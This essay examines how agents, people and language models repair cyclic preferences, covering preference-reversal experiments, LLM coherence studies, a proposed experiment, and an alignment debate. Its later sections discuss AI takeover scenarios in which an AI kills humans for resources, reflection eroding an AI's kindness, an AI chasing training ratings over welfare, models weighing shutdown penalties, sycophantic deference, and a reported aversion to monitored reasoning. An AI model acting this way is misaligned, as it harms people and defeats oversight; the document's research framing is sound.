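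An agent with the ranking B, C, A would refuse the opposite change for the same reason. All six strict rankings pass this test, and a trader can't money-pump an agent that holds any of them, so the agent has no reason, from either reflection or exploitation, to reconsider its ranking. It might even learn that reflecting in a different order would have given it another ranking, and conclude that it was lucky to end up with the one it has.

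The cycle also does surprisingly well on the same test. Changing to the ranking A, B, C would affect only the choice between A and C, and since the agent currently prefers C, that choice gives it a reason to refuse the repair. Only the expected loss from being pumped counts in favour of changing, so a cycle might last as long as a ranking in an agent that expects to meet few traders.

Preferential gaps are less protected from change. Thornley concedes this about his own proposal, which relies on an AI system keeping its gaps. If an agent with no preference between A and C comes to prefer A, it will choose A over C in future, and its current preferences give it no reason to object. The same is true if it comes to prefer C. An agent that has merely suspended a preference to break a cycle may therefore regain or reverse it later, with no reason to resist either change.

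## What people change when their inconsistent choices are exposed

Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have studied how people respond when caught making inconsistent choices. Many of these experiments concern preference reversal, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. These answers can form a preference cycle, and to stop reversing, the person has to change the choice or at least one of the prices.

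### Two bets and a sum of money

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) ran three experiments with pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet offered a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize. Participants chose between the bets in each pair and later bid for each bet separately. The experiments varied whether people bid as buyers or sellers, and whether they played the bets for real or earned an hourly wage. People who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

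Suppose Ann chooses a 9 in 10 chance of $10 over a 3 in 10 chance of $30, but prices the safer bet at $8 and the riskier bet at $10. Her preferences then form a cycle with any sum between the two prices, such as $9. She prefers the safer bet to the riskier bet, the riskier bet to $9, and $9 to the safer bet.

If she will trade at the prices she names, a trader can sell her the riskier bet for $10, swap it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet back for $8. She then has no bet and $2 less than she started with. She can break the cycle in three ways:

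| What Ann changes | Link she reverses | Ranking she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Prices the riskier bet below $8 | Riskier bet over $9 | $9, safer bet, riskier bet |
| Prices the safer bet above $10 | $9 over safer bet | Safer bet, riskier bet, $9 |
| Chooses the riskier bet | Safer bet over riskier bet | Riskier bet, $9, safer bet |

A smaller change would reduce her losses without making her consistent. If she cut the price of the riskier bet to $8.50, the trader would make only 50 cents a lap, but her preferences would still form a cycle, with a sum such as $8.25 replacing the $9. If she would also pay $1 to swap the riskier bet for the safer one, she would have to cut the price to $7 to leave the trader no profit.

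People like Ann may not have cyclic preferences. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, points out that the pattern could instead violate procedure invariance, the assumption that different ways of asking about a preference produce the same answer. Ann may have a consistent ranking of the bets but be bad at pricing them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation is of this second kind. They suggest that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. If people adjust too little, they overprice the bet with the larger prize. The size of the prize has less influence when people choose between two bets. On this account, the price of the riskier bet is the error, so one would expect people to correct that price.

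### Which answer moves

Experimenters have run this kind of pump on real participants, so that anyone who reversed lost money. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, brought arbitrage, or trading for profit on mismatched prices, into the study of reversals. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, reported that reversals become less common in such settings. But we can't tell from this drop which preference changed, because any of the three changes in the table would produce it.

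In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) report that participants stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the values they had stated for lotteries. Lowering the value of the safer bet alone would have made the mismatch worse, so they must have lowered the value of the riskier bet, as in the first row of the table. This is the general pattern, but some participants may instead have raised the value of the safer bet or switched their choice.

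Cherry and colleagues also found that market-like discipline in one setting changed people's answers in a second setting that had none, even when the second setting involved hypothetical choices or environmental lotteries. This suggests that people were doing more than avoiding exploitation, because anyone who only wanted to stop losing money could have gone back to their old prices once the discipline was gone.

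People can also become consistent without anyone trying to exploit them. In Cox and Grether's *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), participants' bids generally agreed with their choices after five rounds of an auction. In Kim and Hoffman's *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (2015), reversals disappeared when people watched the lotteries being played before making any decisions. Both results make sense if people start with a poor idea of what a bet is worth in money and improve with experience.

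In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed data from earlier experiments and found that incentives to state true values brought prices and choices closer together overall. With those incentives, a model in which people have stable preferences but make errors fits the data as well as any model could. If that model is right, many of these participants had a stable ranking that they sometimes reported wrongly, rather than a preference cycle.

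If people tend to change their answers in the same direction, that is evidence against the simplest order-based rule. Suppose everyone in these experiments behaved like the agent that stood by its earlier answers. After choosing the safer bet, someone who priced it first would have to give the riskier bet a lower price to stay consistent, while someone who priced the riskier bet first would have to give the safer bet a higher price. If the order of pricing varied, some people would lower a price and others would raise one. A general tendency to lower prices suggests that people treat the riskier bet's price as the doubtful answer wherever it comes in the sequence.

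This doesn't entirely rule out an effect of question order. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants chose before they named prices, so people who stood by their first answers would also keep their choices and change their prices. In a better test, half the participants would name prices first, and researchers would check whether that half was more likely to give up their choices.

These experiments also don't show that people give up the weakest preference in the cycle. Ann's prices show the difference in dollars between the two bets, but her choice shows only which bet she prefers. To compare the strength of that preference with the other two, the experimenter would also have to ask what she would pay to swap one bet for the other.

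### Letting people correct themselves

Other researchers have shown people their own inconsistencies and let them decide how to respond, without taking their money. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, earned about $14 on average for an hour, including $7 for turning up. The lotteries had prizes of up to $30.

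One of the rules was transitivity. If participants selected it and then chose A over B and B over C, they would automatically get A over C. Participants who didn't select it would choose between A and C themselves. Another rule was the opposite of transitivity, under which the same two choices led to C over A, completing a cycle. Eighty-three percent of participants selected transitivity, and 11 percent selected its opposite.

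Participants then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because they tend to produce violations. Of those who had selected transitivity, 43% broke it at least once. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing, and any of their revised answers could count for payment.

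| What participants did about a conflict | Transitivity (41 conflicts) | Opposite rule (22 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 5% | 50% |
| Changed nothing | 17% | 23% |
| Did both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule | 12% | 27% |

The second column makes it unlikely that participants were just doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. The screens described both rules in the same neutral language, but nobody rearranged transitive choices into a cycle to satisfy the opposite rule. Most people who noticed a cycle in their choices wanted to get rid of it, although about one conflict in six was left unchanged.

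This experiment can't show which of the three choices people tended to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that they didn't design it to compare original and revised choices in detail, for example to see whether people became more or less cautious. In the 27 conflicts that make up the 66%, people changed at least one choice, but it might have been a different kind of choice each time.

The order in which people revise their choices may affect whether they repair a conflict at all. Across all the rules in the experiment, participants left 31% of conflicts alone the first time they could revise their choices for a given rule, and 40% the last time. That difference could easily be due to chance. But in a second version, where making one's own choice instead of following a rule cost $1, the figures were 33% and 65%, a much clearer difference. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people were getting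 tired. A person with many cycles might therefore repair the ones they notice early and keep the rest.

Participants also dealt with each conflict separately. Changing a choice to satisfy one rule could break another rule they had selected, and the experiment didn't show them these new conflicts. They could make a sensible correction and still be inconsistent, like Grace's entity with its fruit.

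A follow-up with 500 people online tested a different rule, called independence. Under this rule, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. One participant, who had switched all their inconsistent choices to fit the rule, wrote that these "were the ones that troubled me most to choose". This fits the idea that people give up their weakest preferences first, but it is only one person's comment.

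Whether a general principle or a particular choice gives way can evidently differ between groups of people. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave the online participants a cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist an intuitive but wrong answer. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the rule.

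Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. The students received $40.25 a session whatever they chose, and 237 of them came back for a second session two to four weeks later. Students compared every pair of five investment plans in three formats. When their choices formed a cycle, a computer program showed them the plans involved and invited them to rank the plans, though they could decline.

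Among the students who attended both sessions, intransitive choices fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. The program also pointed out cases where a student had answered the same question differently in two formats, and students revised 46.0% of these. When it offered them the same chance to revise answers that already agreed, they did so only 1.9% of the time. So an invitation to reconsider was rarely enough to make students change their answers when there was no inconsistency to correct.

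Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the variance of the errors in students' answers fell by 70% in this experiment, but they found no systematic change in how much risk students were willing to take. Their estimates of average risk aversion are noisy, so they might have missed a small shift. In preference reversal, putting a price on a bet seems to introduce a particular error that many people make and then correct in the same way, whereas choosing between pairs of investment plans may produce errors in either direction.

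If random errors cause the cycles, a weak preference is more likely to give way than a strong one, because a lapse can easily reverse a close decision but will seldom reverse an obvious one. Someone who later corrects the lapse will seem to be following weakest-link repair, even if they never compare the strengths of their preferences. However, the estimates assume that each student has a consistent underlying attitude to risk, so they can't establish that such an attitude exists.

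### When an arbitrary first answer sticks

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball and two bottles of wine. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase.

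Students whose social security numbers were in the highest fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the lowest fifth offered about $16. An irrelevant number had influenced how much they would pay for everything, but they still ranked the items sensibly. Nearly all of them valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

Another of their experiments varied the order of the numbers. Participants said how much money they would want for listening to several unpleasant sounds. One group considered payments of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, while another considered 90, 50 and then 10. The group that started with 90 cents asked for more, and the effect of the first number persisted even after both groups had considered all three. Their valuations depended on the order in which they saw the same numbers, which is a form of path dependence.

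Later researchers found much weaker effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used the same kind of manipulation and found very little effect on ordinary goods and none on lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the experiments with unpleasant sounds in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014). Their effect was smaller than in the original experiment and not statistically significant.

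Even the original effect supports only part of the order-based argument. Like the agent that stood by its answers, the students gave later valuations that fitted their earlier ones. But their first answers reflected a number unrelated to the product, whereas the agent's first answer expressed a preference it already had. The students also had no cycle to repair. These experiments show how a first answer might influence later ones when people are unsure what something is worth, but they don't show anyone giving up a preference because it came last.

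The null result for lotteries is especially relevant because the preference-reversal experiments also use lotteries. If a first number has little influence on what people will pay for a bet, question order is a weaker explanation for their revisions. The human evidence favours the view that people correct answers they have reason to doubt. Order probably has more influence when they have no more reason to doubt one answer than another.

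### Whether there was a preference to uncover

To say that people correct errors implies that there was a right answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck call a choice a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding the rule it breaks. Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would want if they deliberated fully and reasoned without error. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that people's attitudes may be too vague to determine a single right answer.

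Thoma criticizes preference purification, an approach in economics that assigns consistent preferences to inconsistent people and uses those preferences to measure their welfare. She accepts for the sake of argument that rationality requires consistent preferences, and she finds money-pump arguments fairly persuasive. But she denies that this requirement gives anyone a particular set of consistent preferences. Rationality may require a person to settle on some ranking even though neither the theory nor their existing attitudes determine which one. She uses the term "precision fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that the person's welfare can already be measured precisely.

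One of her examples is a preference cycle over flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Like the agent with three criteria, someone who counts advantages will prefer D to C, E to D and C to E. The preferred flat in each pair wins by two advantages to one, so if the person considers only the number of advantages, all three preferences are equally strong. The person could deliberate for a long time without finding a reason to change one preference instead of another.

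Thoma makes a similar point about the Allais paradox, which involves two choices between lotteries. In the first, people can take €250 million for certain or a gamble that pays the same sum 89% of the time, €1.25 billion 10% of the time and nothing 1% of the time. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of €250 million and a 10% chance of €1.25 billion. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance at the larger prize in the second, which no expected-utility maximiser who cares only about money would do. They could become consistent by being bolder and taking the gamble in the first choice, or by being more cautious and taking the smaller but likelier prize in the second. Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact about them determines which change better reflects their attitude to risk.

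The experiments don't refute her, because a student who ends up with a consistent ranking of investment plans may have discovered what they wanted all along or may have just picked a ranking. A large group who picked arbitrarily might also show no overall shift towards or away from risk, since their picks could cancel out. Giving people the same decisions again a few weeks later would help to tell these possibilities apart, but most of the students who returned to Benjamin and colleagues' laboratory faced different sums of money.

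Preference reversal is a harder case for Thoma's view, at least as a general account of inconsistency. If vague attitudes were the whole explanation, we would expect some people to lower the price of the riskier bet, some to raise the price of the safer bet and others to change their choice. A common tendency to lower prices suggests that people's attitudes were more definite than that. Thoma can accept this, since she doesn't claim that all inconsistencies come from vagueness. Her argument applies to people whose attitudes don't settle which preference to change.

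For those people, something else has to determine the outcome, and Thoma worries that it will be the values of whoever is correcting them. Economists who want to help consumers often assume that people really prefer the healthier option, and some methods for removing bias from risky choices treat people as if they ought to be neutral about risk. These assumptions don't simply reveal what the person wanted, though they may make good policy. The order of the questions could also determine the outcome, without anyone intending it.

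Thoma also distinguishes two ways of becoming precise. Someone might form a more exact view of how much a short commute matters, or might choose a ranking of flats and stick to it while their desires stay as vague as before. In the second case, she thinks there may still be no fact about which flat is best for them. Their choices would be consistent, but a different ranking would have served their desires equally well.

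Benjamin and colleagues' data might show whether order has this kind of influence, because they randomized the order of questions within each format and published a data appendix. Some students had a cycle of three plans and broke it by reversing one preference. If question order made no difference, about a third of these students would have reversed the preference they stated last. A much higher proportion would suggest that students were standing by their earlier answers, even though they could see all three plans when they made the correction.

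## What language models show about resolving inconsistent preferences

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times and wipe the conversation after every answer, which they can't do with a person. Models should therefore be good subjects for finding out which preference in a cycle gives way. But this requires models that have cyclic preferences, and researchers disagree about how orderly models' preferences are.

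### How often models' preferences loop

The main evidence that language models have consistent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs of events from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, then sampled triples of events and checked them for cycles. More capable models had fewer cycles, and in the largest models less than 1% of triples formed one. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

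A cycle rate below 1% is a strong result, but 500 events make 20,708,500 triples, so a rate just under 1% would still leave roughly 200,000 cycles. The models tested, which include GPT-4o, are also well behind today's.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to document human biases. On questions of preference, the larger and more advanced models answered more like people. People reverse their preferences between bets, so a model that becomes more human-like won't necessarily become more consistent.

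Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, reach a conclusion nearly opposite to that of *Utility Engineering*. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all now have newer successors. Each model played a game in which it picked 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. Picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or a loss of computing power, rated from 0 to 10 in severity. Another version had no penalty, but picking 2 earned the model free time. Testing the eight models on six versions of the game gave 48 combinations, with 50 answers at each level of severity.

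Five combinations (10.4%) met the paper's standard for meaningful coherence, and 26 (54.2%) showed no trade-off. The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 8.3%, which matches only one of the two categories the paper counts as coherent.

The two papers conflict less than these numbers suggest, because Mikaelson and colleagues don't test for cycles. They test whether a model gives up points as the penalty gets worse, and they count it as coherent only if its answers shift substantially and in one direction. Claude Opus 4.1's answers about shutdown didn't vary with severity, so that pairing of model and threat falls in the no-trade-off group. But an agent that always takes more points, whatever the penalty, has transitive preferences, and the prompt had told the model to maximise its points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded strongly to restrictions on its capabilities, but too irregularly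 to count as more than a weak trade-off. The paper is therefore good evidence that these models don't weigh such threats steadily, but it doesn't measure how often their preferences form cycles.

A cycle in a model's stated preferences matters mainly if those preferences affect what the model does. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether they do in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), using five unnamed frontier models from two companies. The models compared every pair from a set of 72 possible donation recipients, and separately ranked 36 of them in a single answer. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When a simulated user wanted advice on where to donate, all five models recommended the recipients they preferred, and they refused more often when the question involved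 recipients they liked less.

The preferences had much less influence on the models' work. In a reading test where correct answers would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no significant difference. On longer tasks that required planning and tool use, Slama and colleagues found no effect. A trader might therefore find a cycle in a model's advice that never shows up in its work. The close correlations between the two methods don't rule out cycles, because the researchers turned the pairwise choices into one score for each recipient before comparing the methods, and a list of scores can't contain a cycle.

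### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, find more inconsistency, but they tested smaller models. Anyone can download the parameters of the seven models they used: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Some are from 2026, though all are much smaller than the leading commercial models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

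When choosing whom to sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues still found inconsistencies when they held the wording and the order of the two options fixed.

Their statistical test is stricter than a search for cycles. Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and makes random errors of the kind usually assumed, it should pick A over C at least 90% of the time. If it does so only 70% of the time, it fails the test, even though its majority choices still rank the options A, B, C. Nearly every model failed on nearly every task, which is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that outright cycles were rare in the larger models they tested.

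Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and answers from one of them at a time, much as three consistent voters can produce a majority cycle. A mixture of rankings often predicted comparisons not used in the fitting better than a single ranking did. Multiple rankings can't be the whole explanation, since one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons.

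If they are right, a model might appear to repair a cycle without changing anything. Suppose it uses the ranking A, B, C in 40% of conversations, B, C, A in 35% and C, A, B in 25%. Across many conversations, it prefers A to B 65% of the time, B to C 75% of the time and C to A 60% of the time, which is a cycle. A trader now starts it with C and offers B, then A, then C, for a small fee each time. If the model keeps to one ranking throughout a conversation, it always refuses one of these trades:

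| Ranking in use | Share of conversations | Link the model seems to drop |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | C over A |
| B, C, A | 35% | A over B |
| C, A, B | 25% | B over C |

The model most often refuses the C-over-A link, which also has the smallest majority. An observer could easily mistake this for a rough version of weakest-link repair. If the model picked a ranking separately for each offer, it would go all the way round the cycle in about 29% of conversations.

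On the factual tasks, some cycles came from errors about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Census data can show which of those answers to correct, but no such data exists for preferences among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

### Showing a model its own cycle

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, came closer to testing repair directly. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long out of date, on cards from *Dominion*, a deck-building card game. For each of 50 random sets of six cards, they asked the model which card in each pair it preferred, and a program listed every cycle in the answers. They then asked the model whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove a particular cycle.

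GPT-4 had far fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, it also chose to remove the cycle every time, under six wordings of the question, half of which asked whether it wanted to keep the cycle.

But GPT-4 only had to answer yes or no. Lucassen and colleagues didn't record which preference it would change, or report whether its choices between cards changed afterwards. The cards are also useful only for winning, so a cycle among them is probably a mistake about the game. Agreeing to correct that mistake tells us little about whether a model would give up something it valued for its own sake.

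The researchers considered measuring the smallest number of preference changes that would remove all the cycles, but decided it was too hard to compute. It is hard for large sets of options, but six cards have only 720 possible rankings, and a computer can try them all. A repeat of the experiment could therefore compare each model's repair with the smallest one available.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues later studied stability by describing futures in which a model's preference between two events would be reversed, and measuring how strongly the model favored each future. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. This hints at weakest-link repair, since a model more averse to losing strong preferences than weak ones has a reason to give up a weak one first. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers took preference strengths from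 a utility function fitted to the model's answers, and the models never had to choose which link of a cycle to lose.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, discusses two other recent experiments. Tak and colleagues (2026) found that language models often violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but much less often when they reasoned at greater length. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed money pumps against models with intransitive preferences. Andrews presents those pumps as showing that the preferences are exploitable, and doesn't mention any preference changing as a result. None of the other experiments described here put a model through a money pump and recorded which preference it gave up.

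Andrews also proposes training models to be coherent. Developers would give a model made-up choice problems and penalise it for inconsistent answers, meaning answers that no utility function fits. He stresses that any utility function would satisfy this test, so developers would still need other ways to judge the model's goals.

The details of training might still favour one repair of a cycle over the others. Suppose a model independently chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.8 and C over A with probability 0.6. Its developers penalise the chance that all three answers form the cycle, which is

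0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432.

Training usually makes the largest adjustments where they reduce the penalty fastest. If it adjusts the log-odds of each choice (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of that choice), the penalty falls at a rate of 0.432 × (1 − p). The adjustment to C over A is therefore four times as large as the adjustment to A over B, and the gap widens as training continues. This penalty would drop the link with the lowest probability, even though nobody chose that outcome. This example is simpler than a real network, where changing one answer also changes others, and the penalties that Andrews describes are more elaborate.

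### Earlier answers and later ones

The surveys of models' preferences provide little evidence about order effects, largely by design. Mikaelson and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. Slama and colleagues likewise measured preferences and behaviour in separate queries.

An experiment on GPT-4o suggests that a language model's earlier answers can influence its later ones. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then give its opinion of him. Its opinion moved towards the side it had argued, and moved further when the prompt had given it an apparent choice of which essay to write. Psychologists explain this pattern in people by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having freely done something that conflicts with one's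 views. A simpler explanation may be enough for GPT-4o, which may just have continued in the same vein because the essay was in its context. Under either explanation, it behaved somewhat like the agent that stands by its answers, but the experiment did not involve a preference cycle.

Models can also abandon an answer easily. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) uses a standard test that counts how often a model changes its answer after a user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Other researchers have found that leading AI assistants commonly defer to users in this way. If a user asks about just one link of a cycle, a model might drop that link to be agreeable.

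How a question presents the options can also affect the choice. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) tests leading models with defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. These differ from the order of offers, but they could easily distort an experiment on that order.

Training also happens in some order, and that order might have the opposite effect. An agent that stands by its earlier answers loses the last of the three links. But a neural network that learns one task and then another often loses some of its ability at the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If preferences behaved the same way, a model that learned the three links one after another would be most likely to lose the first.

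The usual way of training on preferences avoids this sequence because it starts by fitting a reward model, which gives each possible response a single score. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) argues that this method is unsuited to intransitive preferences, which are common when AI judges rate responses on several criteria at once. If the judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by the same majority, the best-fitting scores are all equal, regardless of the order in which the judges gave their verdicts. The language model is then trained on these scores, which no longer show the cycle.

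### An experiment with six orders

To find out which link a model gives up, an experimenter could first train it to have a cycle. An ordinary reward model can't have one because it gives each response a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative, a preference model proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2025 that gives each response a list of numbers. In a simple case, the lists for three responses can be drawn as arrows spaced evenly around a circle, with each response beating the next.

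The experimenter should invent the options, such as three imaginary metals A, B and C, so that the model has no earlier opinion of them. The experimenter would train the model to pay up to 5 credits to swap B for A, 3 to swap C for B and 1 to swap A for C, then check these prices in separate conversations. Checking for side effects would also be worthwhile. Ishikawa and colleagues describe work by Chua and colleagues (2026), who trained models on text that claimed consciousness. The models also acquired preferences that the text never mentioned, including an aversion to having their reasoning monitored. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1.

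The experimenter should first confirm that the model gives all three cyclic answers within one conversation when nothing depends on consistency. Otherwise the cycle might come from combining conversations in which the model followed different rankings, and the model would seem to give up a preference when it was only following one of those rankings.

In the main trial, the experimenter warns the model that a trader will exploit any inconsistency, then asks about the three links in one of their six possible orders. Afterwards, the experimenter asks about all three pairs again, in random order, to see which preference has changed. A second version trains copies of the model on the links in each of the six orders. Three simple rules make different predictions:

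| Order of links | Stands by earlier answers | Later training overwrites earlier | Drops the weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | C over A | A over B | C over A |
| A over B, C over A, B over C | B over C | A over B | C over A |
| B over C, A over B, C over A | C over A | B over C | C over A |
| B over C, C over A, A over B | A over B | B over C | C over A |
| C over A, A over B, B over C | B over C | C over A | C over A |
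| C over A, B over C, A over B | A over B | C over A | C over A |

A trader following the usual money pump can produce only three of these orders, one from each starting option. To produce the others, the experimenter has to ask questions instead, or hand the model a different metal before each offer.

The trial needs to vary the strengths of the preferences independently of their order. If C over A were always the weakest link, a model might drop it because of an unrelated bias, such as one against the name of metal C, and seem to be following a strength rule. Making each link the weakest in turn gives 18 combinations of strength and order. In six of them, the last link is also the weakest, so keeping earlier answers and dropping the weakest link give the same result. The two rules give different results in the other 12. With 50 conversations for each combination, the trial would take 900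 conversations per model, far fewer than the 3,300 answers that Mikaelson and colleagues collected from each of theirs.

The experimenter should also include a cycle whose links are all equally strong. Strength can't determine which link gives way in that cycle, so order might decide it, even in a model that otherwise drops the weakest link.

Reasoning could change which rule a model follows. A model that answers immediately considers one pair at a time, but one that first writes out the whole cycle can compare the strengths of the preferences. Tak and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduces violations, so this is worth testing by running every combination with and without reasoning.

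The last step is to check whether the repair transfers to new contexts. A model that repairs its cycle in one conversation will normally have the cycle again in the next, because its parameters haven't changed. To make the repair last, the experimenter could train a copy of the model on its own revised answers, then let it choose freely between the metals in unfamiliar settings, such as advising a customer or managing a warehouse. The results from Slama and colleagues suggest that a new preference might affect the model's advice but not its behavior on longer tasks.

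Even small changes in wording could matter. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the incoherence of models' probability forecasts by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against them, and found that irrelevant details could increase it tenfold. If the retrained model ranks A above C in the original questions but picks C when managing a warehouse, it has learned a new answer to those questions and kept its old preference elsewhere.

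## What this implies for weak pro-human preferences in a trained AI

Experiments on imaginary metals could show how current models repair a preference cycle, but the preference that matters most is any concern a far more capable AI might have for humans. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have argued for years about whether such an AI would care slightly about humans and whether that concern would last. They rarely mention preference cycles, but they disagree about what an AI would do when it noticed that its preferences conflict.

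### The dispute over caring a little

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI wholly indifferent to humans would kill them, because it could use living things and the sun for energy and would have a reason to stop humans from building a rival. He notes that horses still exist because some people like having them around, and that an AI that felt the same way about humans would let them live. But he thinks getting an AI to keep even a tiny bit of concern for humans, once it was extremely capable and had reflected on its values, would be nearly as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

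Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the main question is whether an AI would care even a tiny bit. He guesses that killing everyone would give an AI only a trillionth to a billionth more resources. Sparing humans would mainly delay the AI, because industrial growth at full speed would wreck their habitat, but he thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks people would pay much more than that to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods they don't believe in.

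He also expects minds to have messy preferences, and more varied preferences are more likely to include some kindness towards weaker creatures. Humans are the only example we have, and he thinks they would devote well over a millionth of their resources to protecting such creatures. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI would care a little, but not one as low as 10%. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die out is that AIs at war with one another couldn't risk even a short delay.

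Soares's answer narrowed their disagreement. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects the AI to build an optimised imitation of humans, which he counts as killing them. He compares this to people who set out to preserve the environment and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what slight care would lead to.

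### What Yudkowsky and Soares expect from reflection

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the same institute, make their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they argue that an AI able to rewrite itself would use its current preferences to decide which preferences to have. They know several people who trace their adult outlook to a thought they had one day at about age six, and who doubt they would have had the same thought later that week. Small twists in an AI's early thoughts could similarly let an odd preference win out over all the others, which would be path dependence caused by thoughts instead of offers.

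Yudkowsky and Soares also expect reflection to remove any slight kindness an AI starts with more often than it strengthens it. They use curiosity as an example. An AI might begin with an urge to explore, notice that the urge is a crude substitute for calculating what new information is worth, and switch to the calculation. Humans keep their curiosity because they have grown fond of it, but an AI might not be fond of its own.

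The argument works well for curiosity, but it applies to kindness only if kindness is also a substitute for something else, which it might be. If an AI learned to be kind because kindness earned high ratings in training, it could come to care about the ratings and drop the kindness when it found an easier way to get them. But an AI that valued people's welfare for its own sake would have no reason to make that switch.

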